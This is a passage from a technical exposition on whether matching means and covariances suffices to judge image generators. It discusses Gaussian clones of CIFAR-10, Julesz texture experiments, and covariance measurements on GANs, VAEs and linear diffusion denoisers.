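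All three have mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance. In the rotated square, the first coordinate is 0 half of the time and ±√2 otherwise, so its variance is ½ × 2 = 1. One of the two coordinates is always 0, so their product is too, and the covariance vanishes. The fourth moment, meaning the average of the fourth power, separates the three:

| Distribution | Covariance matrix | Fourth moment of the first coordinate | Fourth cumulant |
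|---|---|---|---|
| Two coin flips | Identity | 1 | −2 |
| The same points turned 45° | Identity | 2 | −1 |
| Standard Gaussian | Identity | 3 | 0 |

The two squares and the Gaussian have the same covariance, so every covariance distance between them is zero. Yet the squared Wasserstein distance is 1.17 between the two squares and 0.81 between either square and the Gaussian, while the total variance of each distribution is only 2. Third moments don't distinguish them either, because all three distributions are symmetric about zero and so have third moments of zero.

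In the bet on two pixels, seeing one pixel doesn't help a gambler guess the other if the pixels are coin flips. With the rotated points, a gambler who sees √2 knows that the hidden pixel is 0, and one who sees 0 knows that it is √2 or −√2. The best straight-line guess is 0 in both cases, but two uncorrelated variables can still contain a lot of information about each other.

Checking the fourth moment as well would catch this example, but not every example. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) describes a non-Gaussian variable that has three possible values and a fourth cumulant of zero. Scaled to variance 1, it equals √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise 0. Its first five moments match those of the standard Gaussian, but its sixth is 9 instead of 15.

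### Rotations that leave the covariance alone

The 45-degree turn is one of many transformations that leave the covariance unchanged. To *whiten* a set of images is to subtract the mean and multiply by C^(−1/2), which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1, so their covariance is the identity matrix I. Applying a rotation Q changes the covariance to QIQᵀ, which equals I, so every rotation of the whitened data has the same covariance.

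This fact is the starting point of *independent component analysis*, which tries to recover independent signals from recordings that mix them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. The recordings are X = AZ, where Z holds the hidden signals, scaled to variance 1, and A is the mixing matrix. The covariance of X is AAᵀ, which stays the same if A is replaced by AQ for any rotation Q. With 3,072 recordings and as many signals, A has 9.4 million entries. The covariance gives 4.7 million equations for them, which leaves a rotation with 4.7 million free angles undetermined.

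Higher-order statistics remove nearly all of this freedom if the signals aren't Gaussian. Forré proves that independent non-Gaussian signals are recoverable up to their order, sign and scale. The fourth cumulant of a weighted sum of independent signals is the sum of their fourth cumulants, each multiplied by the fourth power of that signal's weight. For two coins combined at 45 degrees, both weights are 1/√2, so the result is ¼ × (−2) + ¼ × (−2) = −1, as in the table. The fourth cumulant is furthest from zero along one of the original signals, so an algorithm can find that signal by searching for the direction with the largest absolute fourth cumulant.

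Rotating independent Gaussian signals of equal variance leaves their entire distribution unchanged, so there is no particular rotation to find. Conversely, del Barrio and colleagues show that if the coordinates are independent both before and after a rotation that thoroughly mixes all of them, the distribution must be Gaussian.

The same trick works on photographs. If we whiten the CIFAR-10 images with their training covariance, rotate them all by one randomly chosen Q, and undo the whitening, the new images have exactly the same mean and covariance as the originals. But each new whitened coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones, so for almost any Q the ships and horses turn into blotches. A generator that produced only such blotches would pass the pooled covariance test.

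### The Gaussian clone

A collection of double exposures can have the same mean and covariance as the photographs it was made from. Each double exposure is made by subtracting the average image from two photographs picked at random, adding the results, dividing by √2 and adding the average image back. If the photographs have covariance C, the double exposures have covariance (C + C)/2 = C, but their fourth cumulants are half as large. Combining k photographs in the same way, with √k in place of √2, divides the fourth cumulants by k. As k grows, the distribution of the combined images approaches the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the photographs.

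In practice, people make clones by starting from white noise and giving it the right covariance, which is easier than this method. The samples look like fog. They have soft patches of light and colour of about the right size, and neighbouring pixels are as similar as in the training images, but there are no outlines or objects. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* describes clones of CIFAR-10 with one Gaussian for each of the ten classes. Images of birds and ships in CIFAR-10 usually have a blue background, so their Gaussians mostly produce bluish fog.

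A mixture of ten Gaussians, one per class, is not Gaussian, because differences between the class means and between the class covariances give it higher-order statistics. The paper tested how much these add by dividing CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles, with birds grouped with the vehicles. A small network trained on the ten Gaussians eventually classified real photographs better than one trained on two. A class-by-class match is therefore stronger evidence of fidelity than a pooled match, though samples from each class's Gaussian are still a shapeless blur.

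One flaw of the clone is that individual pixels can take values that are impossible in a photograph. If a pixel has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation puts nearly 5 per cent of samples below 0 (black) or above 1 (white). Clipping these samples to the permitted range removes the flaw but changes the covariance slightly.

A more important difference is in the filter responses. An edge filter subtracts the brightness on one side of a small region from the brightness on the other. In a photograph, its response is close to zero over sky, walls and skin, and large at the few places where an outline crosses the region. Statisticians call such responses *sparse*, meaning that their distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian of the same variance. In the clone, every filter response is Gaussian, because it is a weighted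 sum of jointly Gaussian pixel values.

Forré mentions the Laplace distribution as one of the usual models for sparse signals in images. If edge-filter responses follow a Laplace distribution, about one in 290 lies more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with one in 16,000 for a Gaussian. A Gaussian clone with the right variance for every edge filter would therefore have far too few strong edges, and too much weak texture in areas that should be smooth.

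Bardone and colleagues use a simplified version of this situation as artificial training data. Their data are Gaussian noise in all directions but two. Along the first, the noise has extra variance, so principal component analysis finds it easily. Along the second, a coin flip replaces part of the noise but the total variance stays at exactly 1, so the covariance matrix does not distinguish this direction from the noise. If the coin flip supplies a share β of the variance, the fourth cumulant there is −2β². They liken the second direction to a small, localised edge filter. The comparison applies to where the information lies, but not to the sign of the fourth cumulant, which is positive for sparse responses.

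The clone also lacks *occlusion*. An object in a photograph hides whatever is behind it, so the brightness can change abruptly at its border. A sample from the clone is a sum of principal components in independent amounts, and no component hides another. Superimposing two samples from the clone in the way described above gives another typical sample, whereas superimposing two portraits gives a double exposure.

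Finally, a Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so reversing every pixel's deviation from the average image, dark for light, gives an image exactly as probable under the clone as the original. The negative of a photograph rarely looks like a real photograph. Object identity also depends on many pixels jointly, but the clone captures only pairwise covariances, so nothing in it requires two eyes, a nose and a mouth to occur together in the right arrangement.

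### Why there is no third-order clone

After a clone with the right mean, and one with the right mean and covariance, we can't build a third that also has the right non-zero third cumulants and zeros from the fourth onwards. A theorem that goes back to Marcinkiewicz in 1939, and which Lukacs covers in a 1970 book, shows that a distribution with any non-zero cumulant above the second has infinitely many non-zero cumulants. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* rules out such a clone for CIFAR-10 for this reason. It would have been useful because comparing successive clones would show what each order contributes.

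For a third-order clone of a single variable, the proof takes a few lines. The cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on are the coefficients in the series

ln E[exp(uX)] = κ₁u + κ₂u²/2 + κ₃u³/6 + …

Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant s > 0 and all higher cumulants equal to 0. The right-hand side is then u²/2 + su³/6, which is negative whenever u is below −3/s. For such u, the average of exp(uX) would have to be less than 1. But exp(y) is never smaller than 1 + y, so the average is at least 1 + u × 0 = 1, which is a contradiction. With s = 1 and u = −6, for example, the average would have to be e⁻¹⁸, or about 0.00000002. If s is negative, values of u above −3/s give the same contradiction.

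The argument assumes that the average of exp(uX) exists and equals the exponential of its series. Forré shows that it does, because the moments grow slowly enough when only finitely many cumulants are non-zero. Marcinkiewicz's theorem itself covers polynomials of every degree. It states that if the logarithm of the characteristic function (the average of exp(itX) for real t) is a polynomial, its degree is at most two. *Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions* explains that a series that stops at a higher order conflicts with the requirement that probabilities can't be negative.

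Individual cumulants can still be zero. Forré's three-valued variable has third, fourth and fifth cumulants of zero, but its sixth is −6. *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity* (2019) derives a bound on how long such a run of zeros can last after a non-zero cumulant.

The theorem allows artificial images with the right third cumulants, but it means that they also have higher-order cumulants, which the clone's designer has to choose. If a classifier or a viewer then tells the clone from photographs, the cause might be structure that the clone lacks or structure that the design introduced. The Gaussian clone avoids this ambiguity, which is a good reason to stop at the second order when building a reference. For closer approximations to CIFAR-10, the researchers resorted to samples from GANs and a diffusion model, whose higher-order statistics are partly right in ways that nobody has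 specified.

### Whether second-order statistics are enough for the eye

A difference between distributions might not matter if no one could see it. Vision scientists spent decades studying which differences people can see in textures, images of roughly uniform material such as gravel, bark or woven cloth. In 1962, Béla Julesz at Bell Laboratories began generating pairs of artificial textures by computer. He placed them side by side and asked whether people saw a boundary without close inspection. The *Julesz conjecture* holds that they can't if the two textures have the same second-order statistics.

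Kingdom, Hayes and Field (2001) warn that the order of a statistic in this literature is easy to confuse with the order of a moment. Julesz's second-order statistics are the full joint distribution of brightness at every pair of points, which determines the covariance and generally contains more information. Textures with the same second-order statistics therefore also have the same covariance, so a visible difference between them shows that textures can match in covariance and still look different. For textures of only black and white pixels, the means and covariance contain the same information as Julesz's second-order statistics, because they determine all four joint probabilities for each pair of pixels.

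Early results supported the conjecture. In the early 1970s, new methods produced pairs of two-dimensional textures that had equal second-order but different third-order statistics, and people could not tell the two textures in a pair apart. Counterexamples followed within a few years. *Bela Julesz in Depth* (Papathomas, Morikawa and Wade, 2019) reproduces one of the most familiar, an image with small triangles in one half and three-pronged anchors in the other. The two halves have identical second-order statistics, but the triangles are closed and the anchors have loose ends.

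*Visual discrimination of textures with identical third-order statistics* (Julesz, Gilbert and Victor, 1978) describes textures that people distinguish effortlessly even though their third-order statistics match. In one such texture, each row and each column of a grid gets a score of +1 or −1 by a separate coin flip, and each pixel is the product of its row's and column's scores, with +1 shown as white and −1 as black. Any two rows are then either identical or negatives of each other, and the picture is full of rectangular blocks with long straight edges.

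In static, each pixel is an independent coin flip, either +1 or −1. Static and the blocky texture both have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix, and any three pixels of the blocky texture are also independent. Its structure appears only in sets of four pixels at the corners of a rectangle, where the product is always +1, so any three corners determine the fourth. On a 32 × 32 grid, static can form any of 2¹⁰²⁴ pictures, while the blocky texture can form only 2⁶³. A generator trained on the blocky texture that produced only static would still match the training covariance exactly.

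Kingdom and colleagues report a later objection to the counterexamples. Chubb and Yellott argued in 2000 that the pair statistics of a finite image determine it completely, which would mean that no two different pictures can have exactly the same pair statistics. This is a serious problem for an experiment that claims to show people two particular pictures with equal statistics. It matters less when covariance is used to test generators, because that test compares averages over a whole distribution of images, and those averages agree exactly for the blocks and the static.

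Julesz himself replaced the conjecture with a new theory in 1981. According to *Colour and Texture Descriptors for Visual Recognition*, this theory explains texture perception by small elements called *textons*, such as elongated blobs of particular widths and orientations. On this theory, what we perceive at a glance depends on how many textons of each kind there are. Detecting a blob is a nonlinear operation on the pixels, and using nonlinear features can also make a covariance test more sensitive.

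People are more sensitive to some statistics beyond covariance than to others. *Efficient processing of natural scenes in visual cortex* reviews experiments in which people had to tell black-and-white textures with various fourth-order correlations from static. The correlations that were much easier to see corresponded to those that carry the most information in photographs of the African savannah. Later work on greyscale textures found that correlations between two points were the easiest to see. Second-order statistics are probably the ones people notice first, although Julesz was wrong that they are sufficient.

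Portilla and Simoncelli asked in 2000 which further statistics would be enough. Their program measures a set of statistics in a photograph of a texture, then starts from Gaussian noise and adjusts it step by step until the noise has the same values. *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition* sorts the statistics into four groups:

- the distribution of brightness and the overall spectrum
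- local autocorrelation, which captures repeating patterns
- correlations between the magnitudes of filter responses at different positions, orientations and scales
- relations between the phases of filter responses at different scales

The first two groups contain the information in the covariance of a uniform texture, plus some facts about single pixels. The magnitude correlations supply much of what the Gaussian clone lacks. At an edge, coarse and fine filters respond strongly in the same place. Their responses may be positive or negative, so the plain correlation between them can be zero even though their magnitudes rise and fall together.

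*Textures vs Non-Textures* reports how well these statistics work on 500 natural images. People's judgements of how much each image looked like a texture correlated very strongly with their judgements of how closely the synthetic version resembled the original. Correlations between response magnitudes ("energies") were among the most important statistics, while kurtosis, the fourth cumulant after scaling to unit variance, mattered little. Heavy tails alone seem to matter less than where strong responses occur and which other responses occur with them.

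The statistics failed to reproduce the images that people didn't regard as textures. The synthesis preserves local edges and repeating patterns but loses the overall layout, so a photograph of a face would become patches of skin and hair in no particular arrangement.

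## Covariance measured on GANs and variational autoencoders

Few published studies measure the covariance of samples from trained generators. The most complete measurement for GANs was a by-product of research on image classifiers, and the most detailed one for VAEs compares a single model with a fitted Gaussian. We can use theory to help interpret both, because for linear generators we can derive the exact covariance matrix that training should produce.

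### Ten GANs trained on CIFAR-10

Maria Refinetti, Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt suspected that a classifier relies on means and covariances early in training and on higher-order statistics later. To test this in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2023), they needed artificial versions of CIFAR-10 that matched the original's mean and covariance for each class but differed in higher-order statistics. The simplest was a Gaussian clone. For a more realistic version, they trained ten GANs, one per class, using a convolutional design from 2016.

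The researchers tracked each GAN during training by measuring the mean-squared difference between the mean of its samples and the mean of the real images in its class, and did the same for the covariance. The GANs trained with the original 2014 method produced attractive images with the wrong covariance and sometimes the wrong mean. With an improved version of the Wasserstein method, both errors shrank towards zero, so the researchers used the Wasserstein GANs.

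This is good evidence that samples can look attractive even when their covariance doesn't match that of the training data, but weaker evidence that the Wasserstein GANs had the right covariance. The mean-squared difference between two covariance matrices is the squared Frobenius distance divided by the number of entries, so the few largest components dominate it. The researchers also plotted the errors separately for the red, green and blue channels, which leaves out every covariance between pixels in different channels. These make up two-thirds of the 4.7 million distinct entries in the full matrix.

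Refinetti and colleagues then trained a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on four versions of CIFAR-10 and tested it each time on real photographs. The versions were the real training images, the Gaussian clone, the GAN images and CIFAR-5m, which other researchers had sampled from a diffusion model.

| Training images | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images | Passes through 50,000 images |
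|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clone, one Gaussian per class | about 50 | 0.13 |
| Wasserstein GAN samples | about 1,000 | 2.6 |
| Diffusion samples (CIFAR-5m) | about 2,000 | 5.1 |

Training lasted 200 passes, so even the best substitute matched the real images only for an early part of it. The class covariances were close in all the versions, which suggests that the differences between the substitutes come mainly from higher-order statistics. How long a substitute matches the real images also depends on the classifier and the data. On CIFAR-100, deeper classifiers trained on the Gaussian clone fell behind those trained on real images very early.

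A simple network with two fully connected layers, working on greyscale images, eventually did better on real photographs after training on the Gaussian clone than after training on the GAN images. The reverse was true for LeNet, a small convolutional network. The researchers suggest that the simple network benefits more from precise means and covariances than from the higher-order statistics that the GANs supply. This would be consistent with the GANs' covariance being close but not exact, although errors in their higher-order statistics could also have worsened the network's performance.

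The paper also uses classifiers to rank the two realistic substitutes. A ResNet18 trained on real images labelled 80 per cent of the GAN samples correctly, while one trained on CIFAR-5m labelled 89 per cent of real test images correctly. These numbers aren't comparable, because the first comes from testing on artificial images and the second from training on them. The ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-5m was also more accurate on real images than one trained on GAN images, which is better evidence for ranking CIFAR-5m above the GAN samples.

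### Why the Wasserstein method helps a linear generator

Cho and Suh (2019) show in *Wasserstein GAN Can Perform PCA* why the two training methods can lead to different covariances. Their data are Gaussian with d coordinates. Their linear generator multiplies r independent Gaussian random numbers by a matrix, where r is usually smaller than d, so all its samples lie on a flat r-dimensional slice of the d-dimensional space.

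Real data land exactly on any such slice with probability zero, so an ideal discriminator can label every point on the slice as generated and every other point as real without error. This holds for every slice, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence that the original GAN minimises stays at its maximum, log 2, even when the generator moves closer to the data.

The Wasserstein GAN instead minimises the smallest average distance between paired real and generated points, which does reward getting closer. The two neighbouring pixels from the bet have variance 0.119 along the diagonal and 0.006 across it. A generator with one random input can produce only points on a line:

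| Line on which the samples lie | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance, at best |
|---|---|---|
| Along the long axis | 0.69 | 0.063 |
| Along the short axis | 0.69 | 0.275 |

The proof for the general case starts with a fixed slice and splits the squared distance between a real point and a generated one into a part perpendicular to the slice and a part within it. The generator can't change the perpendicular part, but it can eliminate the other by reproducing the distribution of the real points' projections onto the slice. That distribution is Gaussian, so a linear generator can produce it. This leaves the average squared distance from the data to the slice, which Cho and Suh prove is smallest for the slice through the first r principal components.

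The best generator therefore has the right variance along the first r principal components and none along the rest, so even perfect training leaves a covariance mismatch when r is smaller than d. When r equals d, the original GAN with an ideal discriminator would also reproduce the data covariance, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal. The Wasserstein method's theoretical advantage thus depends on having fewer random inputs than output coordinates, as image GANs usually do.

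Reaching this optimum in practice requires a second network, the *critic*, which replaces the discriminator. The Wasserstein distance is the largest possible difference between a function's average over real data and its average over generated data, among functions whose output changes by no more than the distance between their inputs. The critic learns to approximate the function that gives this largest difference. Two common ways to enforce the limit on how fast the function changes are to clip the critic's weights to a small range and to penalise steep gradients.

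Cho and Suh tested both on Gaussian data with 32 coordinates and 100,000 samples. With a linear generator, the Frobenius distance between the generated and true covariances came close to the best possible value within a few hundred iterations. With gradient penalties, the remaining gap shrank when they enlarged the critic or the training set.

*Understanding GANs* (Feizi, Farnia and colleagues, 2017) reports less success with a problem of the same size. Its linear generators converged to different poor solutions depending on the starting weights, and weight clipping did much worse than the gradient penalty. Different optimiser settings may explain why Cho and Suh got better results. For their main comparison, Cho and Suh started with a learning rate of 0.001 and divided it by ten every five passes, while Feizi and colleagues list rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 and do not mention reducing them.

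### From linear generators to deep ones

Feizi and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the linear generator with a deep network of three hidden layers, each with 64 units. In most runs, the covariance error did not approach zero even after 20,000 passes through the data. In some runs it oscillated, and changing the activation function made it much worse. The data were Gaussian with only 32 coordinates, so the complexity of photographs cannot explain the failure.

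The theorem on principal components doesn't apply to nonlinear generators, because it assumes that all samples lie in a flat subspace. A nonlinear generator can bend its output into extra dimensions. For example, it can turn a single standard Gaussian input z into the pair (z, z² − 1). These coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 2, so the covariance matrix has full rank even though there is only one input. Similarly, samples from a deep GAN with 100 inputs can vary along more than 100 principal components.

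A more general argument does apply to deep Wasserstein GANs. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the product of two pixels differs between any two images by at most √2 times the distance between them, so the average product differs between real and generated images by at most √2 times the Wasserstein distance. The mean of each pixel differs by at most the Wasserstein distance itself. A generator at a small enough Wasserstein distance from the real images must therefore have nearly the right covariance, whatever its architecture.

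A small Jensen–Shannon divergence gives a similar guarantee, but a value of log 2 gives none. For images, even the Wasserstein bound is loose, because the distance adds up errors from thousands of coordinates. A low training loss is even weaker evidence, because the critic is a finite network and may miss a difference. The true Wasserstein distance can then be much larger than the estimate from the loss.

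*SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs* (2019) extends convergence proofs to generators with a single nonlinear layer. These generators are much simpler than the convolutional GANs that Refinetti and colleagues trained, so the agreement between those GANs and the linear theory is encouraging but doesn't confirm that the same mechanism operates in them.

Restricting a GAN's critic to quadratic functions makes matching the covariance the explicit aim of training. Feizi and colleagues proposed such a *quadratic GAN*, whose objective depends on the data only through the training covariance. Its best linear generator reproduces the first r principal components of that matrix. *A Convex Duality Framework for GANs* (2018) derives the same solution in a different way.

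This restriction greatly reduces the data required. With an unrestricted critic and 32 coordinates, the squared Wasserstein error falls as n^(−1/16), where n is the number of training samples, so halving the error takes 65,536 times as many samples. With the quadratic GAN, the corresponding bound halves when n is four times as large. *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) proves that with unrestricted critics, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension even when some generator in the family matches the true distribution exactly.

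A quadratic critic ignores higher-order statistics and may even confuse means with variances. Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, analyse a linear GAN whose discriminator depends only on the average products of coordinates, without subtracting the means. Such a discriminator cannot distinguish a coordinate with mean 1 and variance 3 from one with mean 0 and variance 4, since the average square is 4 in both cases.

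Bond and Doğan also found that training can stop at a generator that only partly lines up with the right components. This can happen when the generator's random inputs have too little variance compared with the hidden signals in the data. They present these mechanisms as proven for their linear model and as hypotheses for deeper GANs.

*pcaGAN* (2024) uses covariance in training a deep GAN that restores damaged or incomplete images, producing several plausible versions of each one. Its training encourages the right mean, total variance and leading principal components across those versions. On synthetic Gaussian data, it came closer to the true distribution, in Wasserstein distance, than two earlier methods. However, this covariance describes the uncertainty about one image, so getting it right for every image does not require comparing the covariance of the generator's whole output with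 that of the training set.

### A VAE and a fitted Gaussian on Fashion-MNIST

For VAEs, the most detailed measurement comes from Riasat, who trained a standard VAE on Fashion-MNIST for 30 passes. The comparison was a Gaussian fitted to the training images along their first 50 principal components. Riasat drew 60,000 samples from each model and compared covariances in those 50 coordinates:

| Measure | VAE | Fitted Gaussian |
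|---|---|---|
| Frobenius distance from the training covariance | 4.92 | 0.25 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for that distance | 4.83 to 5.04 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Distance between correlation matrices | 3.125 | 0.210 |
| RV coefficient | 0.9835 | 0.9999 |
| FID (lower is better) | 72.02 | 192.39 |

The five largest eigenvalues of the training covariance are 19.81, 12.11, 4.11, 3.38 and 2.62, so its Frobenius norm is about 24. The VAE's distance from the training covariance is about 20 per cent of that norm, and the Gaussian's is 1 per cent. The formula for Gaussian data gives a sampling error of about 0.20 for 60,000 draws from those five eigenvalues alone, and the other 45 add to it. The Gaussian's distance of 0.25 is about what a perfect generator would get, and the VAE's is about twenty times larger.

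The Gaussian's results support the earlier explanation of why a bootstrap interval can exclude its own measured distance. The Gaussian has exactly the covariance of the training images, so its measured distance contains one round of noise from drawing its samples. Redrawing both sets adds two more rounds of about the same size. The typical distance should then rise by a factor of √3, from 0.25 to 0.43, which is close to the middle of the reported interval. This effect isn't visible in the VAE's interval because the VAE's real error is much larger than the noise.

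Some of the VAE's principal components also pointed in the wrong direction. Its first component was 11 degrees from the real one. The subspaces spanned by the first three components differed by up to 44 degrees, probably because the third and fourth eigenvalues are close together, so a modest error can mix those components.

FID, which compares means and covariances of features from a pretrained network, ranks the two models in the opposite order. This is plausible, since Gaussian samples are shapeless blurs while VAE samples are recognisable as clothes. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because Riasat computed FID on 10,000 images without explaining how samples with 50 coordinates became images with 784 pixels.

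The natural method is to add up the 50 components using the sampled weights. This leaves out the other components, so some of the Gaussian's poor score could come from missing detail. To separate the two effects, one could compute the FID of real images rebuilt from their first 50 components, or fit the Gaussian to all 784 pixels.

The experiment confirms that FID and pixel covariance can rank models differently. It is weaker evidence about VAEs in general, because it covers one model on one dataset, and the Gaussian has the right covariance by construction.

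### Whether the diagonal posterior is the cause

Riasat attributes the VAE's error to the diagonal covariance of its *posterior*, the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to an image. Riasat argues that the diagonal covariance makes it hard for the VAE to reproduce correlations in the data, and calls the result "dependence collapse", but concedes that the decoder could in principle create the missing correlations.

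The measurements don't fit this account. Riasat compared the covariances along the principal components of the real images. Principal components are uncorrelated by definition, so the training covariance is diagonal in these coordinates and the VAE has no correlations between components to lose. If its samples contain any, the VAE introduced them.

The distance between the correlation matrices, 3.125, shows how much correlation the VAE added. Over the 2,450 off-diagonal entries, it amounts to a root-mean-square correlation of 0.063, compared with zero in the real images. The same calculation for the fitted Gaussian gives 0.0042, almost exactly the sampling error of 1/√60,000. Riasat also reports that several regression slopes between components had the wrong sign in the VAE's samples, but the real slopes are zero apart from rounding error, so their signs are meaningless. The VAE's slopes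 range from −0.35 to 0.66, which is evidence that it added correlations rather than lost them.

There is also a theoretical objection, because independent codes can produce correlated pixels. A VAE generates an image by decoding a random code, usually from a Gaussian with independent coordinates, and doesn't use the posterior. If the decoder multiplies the code by a matrix W, the output has covariance WWᵀ, and a suitable W can produce any covariance matrix whose rank is at most the number of code coordinates.

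The diagonal posterior could still contribute to the error indirectly, by affecting what the decoder learns. This doesn't happen in a linear VAE. If the decoder adds noise of variance σ² to every pixel, the ideal posterior covariance is σ²(WᵀW + σ²I)⁻¹, and we can always rotate the codes to make this matrix diagonal without changing the generated images. With a nonlinear decoder, different images may need different rotations. The diagonal posterior might therefore contribute to the error, but Riasat's experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

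The direct test is to train two VAEs that differ only in their posterior and compare the covariances of their samples. *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025) compares full-covariance posteriors with diagonal ones on several datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, and reports that the full-covariance posteriors give better calibration and clustering and sharper reconstructions. These results concern how the model represents and reconstructs existing images, so they don't show whether new samples have a more accurate covariance.

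Another possible cause is that the codes of real images, taken together, don't follow the fixed distribution that the VAE samples from. When generating images, the decoder then receives codes unlike those it saw in training. If decoding the codes of real images gives roughly the right covariance but decoding random codes does not, the problem lies in the distribution of the codes.

### Missing variance in VAE samples

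Part of a VAE's covariance error can come from the way people draw samples. A common VAE decoder outputs an average image, and a full sample from the model is this average plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every pixel. People usually leave out the noise because it looks like static. The covariance of the full model is the covariance of the decoder's output plus σ²I, whether or not the decoder is linear, so leaving out the noise lowers the variance by σ² in every direction.

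A linear VAE with k code coordinates amounts to probabilistic principal component analysis, which Tipping and Bishop described in 1999. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d be the eigenvalues of the training covariance. The maximum-likelihood fit sets the noise variance σ² to the average of the discarded eigenvalues, λₖ₊₁ to λ_d. The noise contributes σ² along each retained component j, so the decoder supplies only the remaining λⱼ − σ².

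| Source of the images | Variance along a retained component | Variance along a discarded component |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | λⱼ | λⱼ |
| Linear VAE, noise included | λⱼ | σ² |
| Linear VAE, noise left out | λⱼ − σ² | 0 |
| Best linear Wasserstein GAN | λⱼ | 0 |

For the two neighbouring pixels and a single code coordinate, σ² is 0.006. With the noise, the VAE reproduces the covariance matrix exactly. Without it, the variance of each pixel drops from 0.0625 to 0.0563, while the covariance between them stays at 0.0563. The correlation rises from 0.9 to 1 because every sample lies on a line. In this example, leaving out the noise strengthens the dependence between the pixels rather than making it collapse.

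Leaving out the noise affects the fine detail in images most. On the idealised CIFAR-10 spectrum with exponent 1.3 and k = 100, the first component loses only 0.02 per cent of its variance, the hundredth loses 7 per cent, and the remaining 2,972 lose all of it.

Adding the noise back restores the total variance but not the texture. It spreads the missing variance evenly over the discarded components, so the 101st gets about a fourteenth of what it should have and the last gets six times too much. This makes the images grainy, which is why people prefer to leave the noise out.

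The loss can be larger if the programmer fixes σ² in advance. For example, training a decoder on half the summed squared error is equivalent to setting σ² to 1. The best linear VAE then drops every component with a variance below 1, and its samples, if drawn without noise, have 1 less variance than the data in each component it keeps. With the Fashion-MNIST eigenvalues, the five largest components alone would give a Frobenius distance of 2.2, a little under half the distance Riasat measured.

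In a linear VAE fitted this way, however, missing noise would not create correlations between principal components, so it can't fully explain Riasat's result. One can measure how much it contributes in a trained VAE with Gaussian decoder noise by adding the noise covariance σ²I to the covariance of the noiseless samples and repeating the comparison with the training covariance.

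## Diffusion models and the order in which statistics are learned

A linear diffusion model reproduces the training covariance but no higher-order statistics, so its samples are Gaussian with that covariance. Deep diffusion models behave much like the linear model early in training and learn higher-order statistics later. The sampling method, especially if it uses guidance, can then change the covariance of the generated samples.

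### The best linear denoiser

The network that predicts the noise in a diffusion model is also called a *denoiser*, because subtracting the predicted noise leaves an estimate of the clean image. Write the noisy image as x₀ + σz, where x₀ is the clean image, z is white noise of variance 1 and σ is the noise level. A linear denoiser multiplies the noisy image by a matrix W and adds a fixed image b, with a different W and b for each noise level. Training minimises the average of

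‖W(x₀ + σz) + b − x₀‖².

Multiplying this out gives products of at most two coordinates. The average therefore depends on the images only through their mean and covariance, whatever else is true of them. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, build their theory on this fact. The best choice is

W = C(C + σ²I)⁻¹ and b = (I − W)μ.

For a single principal component with mean zero and variance λ, the denoiser multiplies the noisy value by a number w. Its average squared error is (1 − w)²λ + w²σ², where σ² is the noise variance. The first term is lost signal and the second is leftover noise. The error is smallest at w = λ/(λ + σ²). The two neighbouring pixels from the bet have component variances of 0.119 and 0.006. At a noise variance of 0.05, the best denoiser keeps 70 per cent of the noisy value along the first component and 11 per cent along the second.

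To generate an image, the sampler starts from strong noise and moves towards the denoiser's estimate as σ falls. With very small steps, each component x of the sample follows

dx/dσ = (x − wx)/σ = σx/(λ + σ²),

which means that x shrinks in proportion to √(λ + σ²). If the starting noise is much stronger than the data, the final variance is almost exactly λ. The sample is a linear function of Gaussian noise throughout, so it is Gaussian too. A perfectly trained linear diffusion model thus passes every covariance test with samples that look like fog.

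Real denoisers are nonlinear, but Wang and Pehlevan cite earlier work showing that a trained network's output stays close to the linear denoiser's at most noise levels.

### Why small components take longer to learn

Gradient descent changes w in proportion to the slope of the error, which is 2(λ + σ²) times the distance of w from its best value. At the low noise levels where the small components form, this rate depends almost entirely on λ. A component with little variance contributes little to the error, so training corrects it slowly.

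Wang and Pehlevan solve for the variance of the generated samples throughout training. They record when each component's variance passes the geometric mean of its initial and final values, which is the halfway point on a logarithmic scale. This time is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the component's variance in the training data, so a component with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long.

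Suppose two components have variances of 1 and 0.01, all weights start at zero, and the lowest noise level is 0.002. An untrained model then produces a variance of only 0.002², or 0.000004, in both components. If η is the learning rate and the unit of time is 1/(2η), their formula gives these results:

| Training time | Large component, share of its true variance | Small component, share of its true variance |
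|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004% | 0.04% |
| 0.62 | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 6.9 | 99% | 0.08% |
| 57.5 | 100% | 2% |
| 626 | 100% | 99% |

The large component reaches its halfway point at time 0.62. The small one takes about 93 times as long, reaching its halfway point at 57.5, so it has barely begun when the large one is almost finished. The ratio is a little below 100 because the starting variance is proportionally closer to the small component's target than to the large one's.

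On the idealised CIFAR-10 spectrum with exponent 1.3, the hundredth component would take about 400 times as long to learn as the first, and the last about 34,000 times as long. A model that has learned only the first hundred components has a relative Frobenius distance of 1.7 per cent. If training followed this law, the covariance would look almost fully learned by Frobenius distance after little more than 1 per cent of the time needed to learn the last component.

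### From linear denoisers to U-Nets

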